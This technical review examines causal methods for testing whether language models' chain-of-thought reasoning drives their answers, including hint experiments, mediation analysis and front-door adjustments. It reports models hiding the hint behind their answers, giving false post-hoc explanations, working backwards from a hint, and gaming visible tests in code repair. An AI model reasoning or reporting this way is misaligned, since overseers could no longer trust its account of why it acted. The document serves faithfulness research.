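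Averaging over many traces gives a more general result. In the hiring experiment, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and applicant name, and continued each trace once from every sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the interview rate after each kind. Calling an applicant overqualified, for instance, strongly encouraged rejection. Each average reflects the places where the model tends to write that kind of sentence, and the effect of a particular sentence may differ.

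The measured effect of a sentence also depends on what replaces it and on how the model continues. Resampling compares the sentence with others the model might have written there, while injecting an error compares it with a specific mistake. Changing the sampling temperature or preventing the model from restating a removed idea changes the continuations, and so can change the measured effect.

For this reason, the effects of single steps don't add up to the effect of the reasoning as a whole. Suppose a trace contains two checks, either of which would catch an earlier mistake. Accuracy is 90% with one or both checks and 40% with neither. Removing either check alone has no effect, but removing both lowers accuracy by 50 points.

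## Experiments with hints: splitting an effect into direct and mediated parts

Suppose a multiple-choice question includes the hint "A professor thinks the answer is B", and B is wrong. The hint may slant the model's reasoning so that the reasoning leads to B (H → R → A), or it may make the model choose B regardless of what the reasoning contains (H → A).

Because the experimenter inserts this common cause, running the same question with and without the hint measures the hint's total effect without confounding. Splitting that effect into direct and mediated parts takes more work, and many studies instead count how often the reasoning mentions a hint that changed the answer.

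### How often models mention the hint

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Turpin's team ordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even where it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for the wrong answer.

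In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Newer open models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. Young (*Lie to Me*, 2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, and a hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Among those runs, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

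These rates depend heavily on the hint and on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' tests and 59% in a study by Chua and Evans. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers, using logic puzzles, found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to side with the user, agreement between classifiers was at times barely better than chance (κ = 0.06). A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the 50-point range across the 12 models is too large to be explained by the choice of classifier.

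A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the answer text. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress mention of it. But part of the gap may arise simply because final answers are usually much shorter than the thinking and leave out most of what it contains.

### Nested outcomes

How often the reasoning mentions a hint doesn't show whether the hint affected the answer directly or through the reasoning. To find out, one has to know how the model would have answered if the hint had changed the prompt but not the reasoning.

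Let h be 1 if the prompt contains the hint and 0 if it doesn't. R(h′) is the reasoning the model writes under setting h′, and A(h, R(h′)) is the answer it gives when the prompt has setting h but the reasoning comes from setting h′. When h and h′ are equal, this is an ordinary run. When they differ, the prompt from one setting is paired with reasoning written under the other, a combination that would not normally occur.

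In this invented example, the numbers are the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, B.

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| No hint in the prompt | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Hint in the prompt | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Writing P(h, h′) for the probability that A(h, R(h′)) is B, the effects are:

- Total effect: P(1, 1) − P(0, 0) = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70
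- Direct effect: P(1, 0) − P(0, 0) = 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15
- Indirect effect with the hint absent: P(0, 1) − P(0, 0) = 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50
- Indirect effect with the hint present: P(1, 1) − P(1, 0) = 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55

The direct effect and the indirect effect with the hint present add up to the total effect, 0.15 + 0.55 = 0.70. With the hint absent, the indirect effect is 0.50, so the sum is only 0.65. The remaining 0.05 comes from the hint and the slanted reasoning strengthening each other: the hint adds 0.15 after ordinary reasoning but 0.20 after slanted reasoning. The reasoning therefore mediates 71% or 79% of the total effect, depending on which indirect effect is used.

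The same table shows the confounding. In the ordinary runs alone, B follows slanted reasoning 80% of the time and ordinary reasoning 10% of the time. This gap of 0.70 overstates the effect of the reasoning, which is 0.50 or 0.55 when the hint is held constant.

In most sciences, nobody can observe the two mixed cells. A patient who has taken a drug can't at the same time have the blood pressure of someone who hasn't, so the mixed cases have to come from a statistical model. With a language model, the experimenter can build them. To get A(1, R(0)), one runs the model without the hint, copies its reasoning, pastes it after the prompt with the hint and lets the model answer. Repeating this with many samples estimates

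P(1, 0) = Σ_r P(R = r | q, h = 0) × P(A = B | q, h = 1, do(R = r))

The first factor describes the reasoning the model writes without the hint, and the second is the probability of B when that reasoning follows the hinted prompt.

### What mediation analysis assumes

Mediation analysis assumes that no unmeasured factor confounds the mediator and the outcome. Randomising the treatment doesn't guarantee this. Even when a trial assigns a drug at random, patients whose blood pressure drops may differ from the rest in ways that affect their survival.

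Pasting in complete reasoning satisfies the assumption because the answer is sampled with fresh noise, independent of the noise that shaped the text. Any shift towards B that the hint causes in the network is part of the direct or the indirect route, not a confounder.

Pasting reasoning into a different prompt can also create a mismatch. Reasoning written with the hint might contain "the professor's choice of B seems right", but the unhinted prompt mentions no professor. The model's answer may then be partly a reaction to the mismatch, which makes it a poor guide to the hint's effect in an ordinary run. In causal terms, this strains the overlap assumption, because the model would hardly ever write such text after that prompt. If models tend to ignore such text, as Macar and colleagues found for single sentences from another context, the indirect effect will look too small. The experimenter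 can at least check the fit by calculating the pasted text's probability under the new prompt.

### Early results with altered questions

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied this analysis to 12 language models. Their treatment was an altered question rather than a hint. For example, GPT-4 changed "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to ask about Neptune. The researchers then paired the original question with the reasoning for the new one, and the new question with the original reasoning.

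The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for two OpenAI models of that period.

| Task | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K word problems | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

On word problems, ChatGPT followed the reasoning almost entirely, which fits the causal chain Bao and colleagues found for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4 followed it much less than ChatGPT on word problems, but more on the other two tasks. Paul and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably use their reasoning, and that more capable models use it less on certain tasks.

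Altering the question, though, creates a severe mismatch between the question and the reasoning. A model given a paragraph about Neptune under a question about Vulcan may notice and work out the answer afresh. GPT-4's smaller indirect effect on word problems could therefore reflect better error detection, and it doesn't show how much GPT-4 relies on reasoning that fits the question. For models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, the researchers used reasoning written by GPT-4, so those results show how the models respond to text they didn't write. Adding a hint is a milder intervention because the question stays the same.

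Paul and colleagues also trained small models to depend more on their written reasoning. Part of the training deliberately taught them to follow mistakes by giving a wrong answer after wrong reasoning. Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points, and the models changed their answers more readily when the reasoning changed, which means the indirect effect was larger.

### Reasoning that never names the hint

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* examines whether a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. The hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, metadata that gives an answer, and black squares that mark the correct option in the worked examples and the suggested option in the question. The main tests covered three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three question sets.

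By the usual count, about 80% or more of the answers that switched to the hinted option came with reasoning that did not acknowledge the hint, and for metadata and black squares the figure was close to 100%. A language model judged whether each answer's reasoning acknowledged the hint, and its individual labels were poor. The reported percentages imply that, in a sample of 100 switched answers, human annotators found 16 acknowledgements and the judge found 14, but they agreed on only five. The overall rate may still be about right, because the judge missed nearly as many acknowledgements as it wrongly reported.

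The paper then pasted reasoning without any mention of the hint into the unhinted prompt and measured the probability of the hinted answer. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was often of similar size. It was larger for Gemma-3-4B on two sets of science questions, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two of the three sets. (Llama-3-8B often wrote empty or meaningless reasoning after a hint, so its results deserve less weight.)

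The route also depended on the hint. Metadata affected the answer mainly directly, while black squares worked mainly through the reasoning. The proposed explanation is that metadata gives the model an answer, so the reasoning adds little, whereas the squares are a subtler cue. Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, behaved differently with metadata. When the reasoning it wrote with the hint was pasted into the prompt without the hint, the hinted answer became less likely.

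Replacing the silent reasoning with three dots also gave mixed results. After the professor hint, it changed 45% of Gemma's answers on easy science questions but none of its 83 answers on StrategyQA. After the metadata hint, Llama-3.3-70B kept 470 of its 471 hinted answers on another set of science questions, so it could evidently get those answers from the prompt without any reasoning.

A further experiment is less convincing. The paper sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would acknowledge the hint:

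faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those acknowledged the hint, and C counts the ways of choosing k attempts. For Gemma with the professor hint, the result came close to 0.9 at k = 16. The paper takes the rise with k as a sign that reasoning which omits the hint is incomplete, and that more attempts would fill in what is missing. But this measure can't fall as k grows, and it rises whenever the model acknowledges the hint only occasionally. Gemma acknowledged the professor in about 17% of its switched answers on the easy science questions. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance, 95% of sets of 16 would contain at least one acknowledgement. The curve is therefore weak evidence about the attempts that didn't mention the hint, and the paper concedes that it can't settle individual cases.

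### How a silent hint builds up

Macar and colleagues traced where in the written reasoning an unmentioned hint has its effect. They gave exam questions with a professor's wrong suggestion to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and sampled 100 answers with the hint and 100 without. On 40 questions, the hint raised the probability of the suggested answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each of these, they picked one piece of reasoning that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the professor.

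Macar and colleagues then pasted the first sentence of the reasoning written with the hint into the unhinted prompt, then the first two sentences, and so on, and let the model finish 100 times from each point. The suggested answer became more common as the pasted text grew longer, usually gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The unhinted model didn't immediately backtrack from the pasted text. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning". They think the hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" was 30% less common when the hint was present.

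The gradual rise alone doesn't show that the hint produced the slant. Every selected text ended in the suggested answer, and a text that reached the same answer without a hint might push an unhinted model towards it in much the same way. The evidence linking the slant to the hint is the comparison between hinted and unhinted runs, including the rarer use of "Wait". Estimating the indirect effect would require pasting in a random sample of everything the model wrote with the hint, including reasoning that went against it. The experiment is better evidence about how text of this kind leads to an answer than about how much of the hint's total effect passes through the text.

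An applicant's name can act as a hint too. In their hiring experiment, Macar and colleagues also compared how often each kind of sentence appeared under names that suggest different genders or ethnicities. Multiplying the difference in frequency by the sentence's effect on the decision gives a rough estimate of the effect that the sentence mediates. If a name made "overqualified" 10 percentage points more common, and that remark lowered the interview rate by 30 points, the remark would account for a drop of about 3 points. They report that such shifts in frequency help explain the model's biases, which the reasoning virtually never mentions.

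### The dispute over silent hints

When a hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, Barez and colleagues treat the omission as evidence that the reasoning misreports the cause of the answer. They require reasoning to identify all the causally important factors and how these relate, but not to describe every internal computation. A hint that changes the answer is one of these factors. They class reasoning that leaves it out and argues for the answer on other grounds as actively misleading.

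In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote a derivation that ended in 4. An analysis of the network's internal activity indicated that the model had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that any short text must compress a computation spread across the whole network, so an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. An explanation that names the hint would also pass the test for mentions even if the hint had no influence. The paper doesn't claim that all reasoning is faithful. In reply, Barez and colleagues agree that these tests can overstate the problem, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

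The two sides disagree mainly about what an explanation is for, and less about the data. The mediation results are good evidence that reasoning that doesn't mention the hint still affects the answer, since pasting it into a prompt without the hint changes the answer. But the reasoning could still be misleading. If the model in the trigonometry example took its final answer from the invented steps, those steps would mediate the hint's effect and still give a false account of where 0.8 came from.

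In the invented example with the professor, someone who reads the slanted reasoning can predict that the model will answer B, but would probably also expect B without the hint, when its probability is only 0.10. Mediation is the right test of whether the text matters. However much it matters, reasoning that doesn't mention the hint still fails as a way to find hidden influences on a decision. This second use is common. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought base a method or a safety argument on the text reflecting the model's actual computation.

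### Mediation without disclosure, and disclosure without mediation

Whether the reasoning carries the hint's influence and whether it honestly reports that influence are separate matters. All four combinations are possible.

| | The reasoning credits the hint | The reasoning doesn't mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The effect passes through the reasoning | It argues that the professor is probably right, and without that argument the model would not choose B | It slants the evidence towards B, and leads to B even in a prompt without the hint |
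| The effect bypasses the reasoning | It credits the professor, but the model would choose B after any text | It discusses the question fairly, and the model chooses B anyway |

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* separates the two experimentally by inserting the influence into the reasoning itself. The model had to list, for example, the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and Einstein appeared in over 99% of ordinary answers. The experimenters inserted a reason to leave him out. The extreme version declared hatred of humans, and the plausible one stated that pseudoscientific groups had exploited his name. They then asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein. Across 50 such lists, these were the results:

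| Model | Extreme reason: item still listed | Extreme reason: disclosed | Plausible reason: item still listed | Plausible reason: disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted reasoning clearly affected the lists, but the models mostly gave other explanations, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The disclosure rates are somewhat too low if the experimenters also asked models that had kept the item, as the count of 30,000 follow-up answers suggests. Among DeepSeek-R1's runs that dropped the item, the true rate could be as high as 63% when the inserted reason was plausible, but no higher than 7% when it was extreme.

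In this experiment, anyone with access to the reasoning could have read the inserted reason there in plain words, and only the later explanation omitted it. By contrast, when a hint in the prompt influences the answer silently, the reasoning contains no trace of it that a reader could easily recognise. A description of disclosure should therefore include where it occurs, whether in the thinking, the final answer or a reply to a follow-up question.

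### Measuring and training the route

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, look for measures that don't need a planted hint. They require three things of faithful reasoning:

- Sufficiency: given the reasoning, little uncertainty remains about the answer.
- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, or I(Q; A | R) ≈ 0.
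- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Reasoning that slants the evidence towards B without mentioning the hint could meet all three conditions. It would determine the answer, the prompt would add nothing further, and different reasoning would lead to a different answer. Completeness in this sense rules out a direct route from the prompt to the answer, but it doesn't require the reasoning to mention the hint.

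To measure these properties, Jia and colleagues block the network's attention from the answer to either the prompt or the reasoning, and record how far the distribution of answers shifts. They also calculate how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes at each token, and compare the prompt's share of that sensitivity with the reasoning's. They checked these measures on difficult science questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also scored better on the sensitivity measures. But blocking the reasoning shifted Qwen3-8B's answers less than the distilled model's, and Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure of necessity is unreliable.

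That conclusion may be right, but the check can't establish it. Acknowledging a hint means disclosing it, while the measure concerns how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. A model could acknowledge hints more often and still depend less on its reasoning, and comparing two models can't distinguish this possibility from a faulty measure.

Their training experiments are more informative. They trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time, and rewarded correct answers. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. In a variant called CoT Gradient, only the reasoning-token positions contribute directly to the weight updates. The model trained this way mentioned the guess far more often.

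The additional mentions of the guess might not have affected the answers, so Jia and colleagues changed the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared how far the answers shifted. After ordinary training, changing it in the prompt had the larger effect. After CoT Gradient training, changing it in the reasoning had about as much effect as changing it in the prompt, or more. The training therefore increased both disclosure and mediation, although neither guarantees the other.

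Models that disclosed a shortcut more often did not always rely on it less. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. The CoT Gradient version followed the hints about as often as the ordinary version, but its reasoning reflected them more often. In a code-repair task, models learned to pass the visible tests by listing the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. Models trained with CoT Gradient still did this, but they usually included the list in their reasoning as well.

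## Using the reasoning as a mediator to correct for hidden bias

An experimenter can add a hint to a prompt and then remove it, but can't do the same with a stereotype or false association that a model learned in training. Several prompting methods try to correct for such biases by calculation. They treat the bias as an unobserved common cause of the prompt and the answer, Q ← U → A, and use the written reasoning as the mediator in Pearl's front-door adjustment.

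### Three conditions and a formula

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, restate Pearl's criterion for language models. The reasoning R satisfies it for the effect of Q on A if:

- R intercepts every directed path from Q to A.
- No back-door path from Q to R is open.
- Q blocks every back-door path from R to A.

In Pearl's example of smoking (Q), tar (R) and lung cancer (A), U is an unmeasured inherited trait that may make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. If smoking causes cancer only through tar, and the trait affects tar only through smoking, data on smoking, tar and cancer are enough to calculate the effect of smoking on cancer.

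The derivation starts with the effect of Q on R. The only back-door path between them is Q ← U → A ← R, which is closed because A is a collider. Setting the prompt and observing it therefore give the same distribution of reasoning:

P(r | do(Q = q)) = P(r | q)

The path R ← Q ← U → A does confound the effect of R on A, but holding Q constant closes it. Back-door adjustment for Q gives

P(A | do(R = r)) = Σ_q′ P(A | r, q′) P(q′)

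Here q′ runs over all the prompts in their usual proportions, whichever prompt q the analyst is asking about. Since R carries the whole effect of Q, setting the prompt changes the answer only by changing how often each piece of reasoning occurs:

P(A | do(Q = q)) = Σ_r P(r | do(Q = q)) P(A | do(R = r))

Substituting the first two results into the third gives the front-door formula:

P(A | do(Q = q)) = Σ_r P(r | q) Σ_q′ P(A | r, q′) P(q′)

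U does not appear in it, so the analyst needs no data on the bias.

### A numerical test

In this invented example, every variable is 0 or 1. Q is one of two wordings of a question, R = 1 means sound reasoning and A = 1 means a correct answer. The hidden factor U is 1 in half of all cases. The wording Q = 1 occurs in 80% of cases with U = 1 and 20% of cases with U = 0, and

P(A = 1) = 0.2 + 0.4R + 0.3U

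Suppose first that the reasoning depends only on the wording and is sound 75% of the time when Q = 1 and 25% when Q = 0. Changing the wording from Q = 0 to Q = 1 then makes sound reasoning 50 percentage points more common. Sound reasoning adds 0.4 to the probability of a correct answer, so the true effect of the wording is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The raw success rates are 0.74 when Q = 1 and 0.36 when Q = 0, and the difference of 0.38 overstates the effect because U = 1 mostly occurs with Q = 1.

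For the formula, the analyst needs the success rate for each combination of reasoning and wording:

| | Q′ = 1 | Q′ = 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Unsound reasoning | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

Weighting the averages by how often each kind of reasoning occurs gives 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.65 for Q = 1 and 0.45 for Q = 0. The difference, 0.20, equals the true effect.

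If the hidden factor also affects the reasoning, so that P(R = 1) = 0.1 + 0.4Q + 0.4U, the true effect is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, but the formula gives about 0.64 × 0.53 = 0.34. It overestimates both the effect of the wording on the reasoning and the effect of the reasoning on the answer. Sound reasoning is 64 percentage points more common when Q = 1, but the wording causes only 40 of those points. Sound reasoning also seems to raise the success rate by 53 points instead of 40, because U = 1 is more common when the reasoning is sound, even with the same wording.

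The next table adds three variations on these two cases.

| Set-up | True effect | Raw gap | Front-door formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| U does not affect R | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| U affects R strongly | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| U affects R weakly: P(R = 1) = 0.2 + 0.5Q + 0.1U | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| U does not affect R, but Q = 1 adds 0.10 to the success rate directly | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| U affects R strongly, and a coin flip decides Q | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

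A weak influence of U on the reasoning biases the estimate only slightly, but the estimate omits any direct effect of the prompt on the answer. This matters because language models often show such an effect, as Wang and colleagues found when they replaced the question and kept the reasoning.

### Sampling, clustering and voting

*Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines Q as the full prompt, which contains the test question and some worked examples (demonstrations). To estimate P(r | q), the method samples 40 reasoning texts, turns each into a vector and groups the vectors into eight clusters. The text nearest each cluster's centre represents the cluster, and its estimated probability is the cluster's share of the 40 texts.

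For the other part of the formula, they would have to combine each representative text with many different prompts. Changing the test question would change what the model has to answer, so they change only the demonstrations. They search the training set for flawed reasoning that resembles the representative text, and show the model one to three such examples with corrected versions. The model then improves the representative text and answers, ten times over. The final answer comes from a weighted vote:

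P(A = a | do(Q)) ≈ Σ_k (share of texts in cluster k) × (share of cluster k's ten answers that are a)

They compare this with self-consistency, which samples 40 reasoning texts and takes the most common answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers. HotpotQA and MuSiQue are sets of questions that require facts from several documents. On both, an answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected wording exactly.

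| Dataset | LLaMA-3-8B, voting | LLaMA-3-8B, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, voting | GPT-3.5, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.4 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 85.4 |
| MATH (algebra) | 56.6 | 62.8 | 58.4 | 70.2 |
| HotpotQA | 52.7 | 58.5 | 41.6 | 58.2 |
| MuSiQue | 41.4 | 48.1 | 46.3 | 50.1 |
| Sentiment analysis | 75.9 | 79.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| Language inference | 65.2 | 68.0 | 66.9 | 71.9 |
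| Fact verification | 83.9 | 86.7 | 82.7 | 86.5 |

The method generates up to 120 texts per question, three times as many as the voting baseline. Extra sampling doesn't seem to explain the gains, since the method also did better on LLaMA-3 with equal compute. The method applies the adjustment only when agreement among the initial answers falls below a threshold. The reported scores use the best threshold for each model and dataset, so the main results somewhat overstate the method's performance.

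The largest gain, on HotpotQA with GPT-3.5, may come from a weak baseline. GPT-3.5 scored only 11.7% with a single reasoning text, but Zhao and colleagues measured 43.9% in their own set-up. In their rerun, voting reached 51.0% and Causal Prompting 51.1%.

Accuracy on misleading inputs is more relevant to bias than overall accuracy. For sentiment analysis, Zhang and colleagues used reviews that had been altered, for example by reversing the opinion about the product feature in question. LLaMA-3 scored 78.7% on these with their method and 73.5% with voting, although voting scored slightly higher on the unaltered reviews. The demonstrations came only from unaltered data, so the model had not seen examples of the alterations.

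Still, the weighted vote differs from the front-door formula in two important ways. The formula averages over prompts in their usual proportions, while the method picks the most useful demonstrations. Picking them at random would be closer to the formula, but in an ablation it cut LLaMA-3's accuracy on MATH from 62.8% to 53.0%, below that of ordinary voting. The model also rewrites the representative text before answering, so its answers don't measure the effect of the original text.

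Zhang and colleagues leave the arrow from U to R out of their diagram for simplicity, but accept that it may exist. They justify the omission with cases where the model reasons well at first and errs only when deriving the answer. But that last step is often part of the written reasoning. They also describe U as a latent concept or implicit reasoning result that the model uses instead of its written steps. Such a hidden conclusion could easily shape the steps too, as Bao and colleagues suspected. And if the model uses that conclusion instead of the steps, the reasoning doesn't intercept every path from prompt to answer.

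### Correcting stereotyped reasoning

*Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar procedure to demographic bias. One of its benchmarks, BBQ, contains questions that invite a stereotyped answer. In one, security staff talk to a Jewish receptionist and a Black receptionist, and the model has to say who stole merchandise. The correct answer is that the thief can't be identified from the text.

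As before, the researchers estimate P(r | q) from cluster sizes, and they estimate the effect of each representative text by showing the model new demonstrations and collecting repeated answers. When a dataset includes correct answers, they create each demonstration by asking the model to write a pair of reasoning texts, one leading to the correct answer and one to the biased answer.

They give a worked case about a retiree and a high schooler discussing risky behaviour. The question is which of them is a risk-taker, and again the text doesn't say. In the initial vote, 60% of the answers named the high schooler. The reasoning fell into three clusters:

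| Representative text concludes | Share of texts | "Can't answer" after demonstrations | "High schooler" after demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't answer | 0.4 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| High schooler | 0.5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Retiree | 0.1 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The weighted vote gives "can't answer" 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.8 and the high schooler 0.2. The result is correct, but the last row is hard to interpret as do(R = r). Its representative text concludes that the retiree is the risk-taker, yet the model never gave that answer after seeing the demonstrations, which apparently led it to correct the reasoning it was supposed to follow.

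With BBQ's eleven categories weighted equally, average accuracy rose from 85.7% with self-consistency voting to 95.7% for LLaMA-3-8B, from 89.0% to 97.7% for GPT-4o mini, and from 94.6% to 96.1% for DeepSeek-R1, but fell from 97.0% to 96.8% for Qwen3-32B. The largest improvement was on questions about age, where GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 99.0%. On the ambiguous age questions, its bias score fell from 0.74 to 0, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is fully stereotyped.

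These are large improvements for two of the models, but the voting baseline, as described, doesn't include corrected examples from the benchmark. Giving it the same examples would show how much the weighting adds. On the age questions, asking for an answer without age bias raised LLaMA-3's accuracy from 66.5% to 94.5%, but GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 60.0% with the same request.

### External knowledge as an instrument

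Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoT*, argue that a model's reasoning probably shares the bias of the model that wrote it, which would break the front-door criterion. Their remedy is an instrumental variable, something that changes the cause and can affect the outcome only through that change. They use external knowledge E, the documents supplied with a question, as an instrument for the effect of R on A. An instrument has to meet three standard conditions:

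- **Relevance:** E affects R.
- **Independence:** E and A have no unmeasured common cause.
- **Exclusion:** E affects A only through R.

If the effect of R is also the same in every case, it equals E's effect on A divided by E's effect on R. Suppose better documents raise the share of sound reasoning from 30% to 80% and the share of correct answers from 45% to 65%. The estimated effect of sound reasoning is then 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4. If the documents also add 10 points to accuracy other than through the reasoning, the estimate becomes 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6, which is too high.

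Wu and colleagues calculate something else. They ask the model to pick out facts in the documents and propose false replacements, which produces altered documents E*. Keeping each reasoning text r as it is, they measure how much the alterations lower the probability of the answer:

score(r) = average of [P(A | E, Q, r) − P(A | E*, Q, r)]

They then choose among the reasoning texts, favouring those with a high score and a high probability, and prompt the model again with the chosen text.

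In their example, the question is where a heavy metal band that collaborated with Onyx on "Judgment Night" was formed. The band is Biohazard, formed in Brooklyn according to the documents. One reasoning text correctly concludes this, while another picks up an unrelated band from Jakarta. When the experimenters change Brooklyn to Chicago in the documents, the model answers Chicago after the correct text but still answers Jakarta after the other. The correct text therefore gets a positive score, and the wrong one gets zero.

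Relevance is plausible, since different documents would normally lead to different reasoning. But the score doesn't use this variation because it keeps the reasoning unchanged, so the instrumental-variable ratio would have zero in its denominator.

An experimenter can make E independent of the model's knowledge by altering the documents at random. Here, the model chooses what to alter, so E can depend on what the model knows. Wu and colleagues say that the model's internal knowledge and the documents are also dependent in ordinary prompts, because that knowledge affects how the model uses the documents. But affecting how a model uses a document is different from affecting the document itself, and random alterations would still be independent of the model's knowledge.

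The exclusion condition fails because the documents are still in the prompt when the model answers. Since r doesn't change, any difference in the answer must come directly from the documents. In the Biohazard example, the answer becomes Chicago even though the correct reasoning still gives Brooklyn. A model that took its answer strictly from the reasoning would keep answering Brooklyn, and the correct text would score zero. The score therefore measures the documents' direct effect on the answer, which a valid instrument must not have.

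The experimenter could get closer to a valid instrument by having the model write new reasoning from the altered documents, then removing the documents before it answers. But an experimenter who can do this can also replace the reasoning directly, which doesn't require an instrument.

The score may still be a good filter because it penalises reasoning that makes the model stop responding to the documents, which is useful when the documents contain the answer. Averaged over four datasets, GPT-3.5 gave exactly matching answers 34.5% of the time with this method and 26.8% with a single ordinary reasoning text. The main comparison didn't include self-consistency voting.

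An earlier method took the mediator itself from outside the model. In *Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Planning with Commonsense Prompting*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2022) had language models break household tasks into steps with help from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. They argue that text from the database is independent of the pretraining data and so meets the front-door criterion. This text is less exposed to the model's bias than reasoning the model writes, but a database of common facts will share many associations with a large collection of web text.

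Another problem is that their mediator combines the retrieved facts with the task and the previous steps. To estimate P(A | r, q′), the analyst would need cases where a mediator that names "watch TV" occurs with a different task, and there are none. Detailed reasoning texts lack overlap in much the same way.

### What remains when the question is fixed

Zhao and colleagues use a conditional version of the front-door adjustment. In their diagram, external knowledge E can affect both the question and the reasoning, and they hold it constant to block the back-door paths this creates. The formula becomes

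P(A | do(Q = q)) = Σ_e P(e) Σ_r P(r | q, e) Σ_q′ P(A | r, q′, e) P(q′ | e)

They describe its assumptions as weaker, and it does allow for an observed common cause of Q and R. But it still assumes that there is no arrow from the unobserved bias to the reasoning.

Since the question doesn't change during a run, they treat it as a constant and drop the sum over q′. That leaves

Σ_e P(e) Σ_r P(r | q, e) P(A | r, q, e)

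The inner sum adds up the probability of reaching A through every possible piece of reasoning, given this question and this context. The total is P(A | q, e), so the whole expression is Σ_e P(e) P(A | q, e). The reasoning no longer appears in the formula, which now averages the model's ordinary probability of answering A over contexts.

The sum over q′ removes the bias. Without it, the front-door formula becomes Σ_r P(r | q) P(A | r, q), which equals P(A | q). In the numerical example, this gives 0.74 for one wording and 0.36 for the other, the same gap of 0.38 that the formula was supposed to correct.

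In practice, Zhao and colleagues estimate each part of the shortened formula as follows:

- For P(e), they find the five things in the documents most relevant to the question and choose a false replacement for each. Each of five altered contexts uses four of the replacements, and its weight depends on their relevance.
- For P(r | q, e), they sample 30 reasoning texts from the original context and choose five representatives by clustering. They then generate new reasoning from each altered context and count how much of it is similar to each representative.
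- For P(A | r, q, e), they take the new texts that are similar enough and count how often the answer differs from the one the representative text gave.

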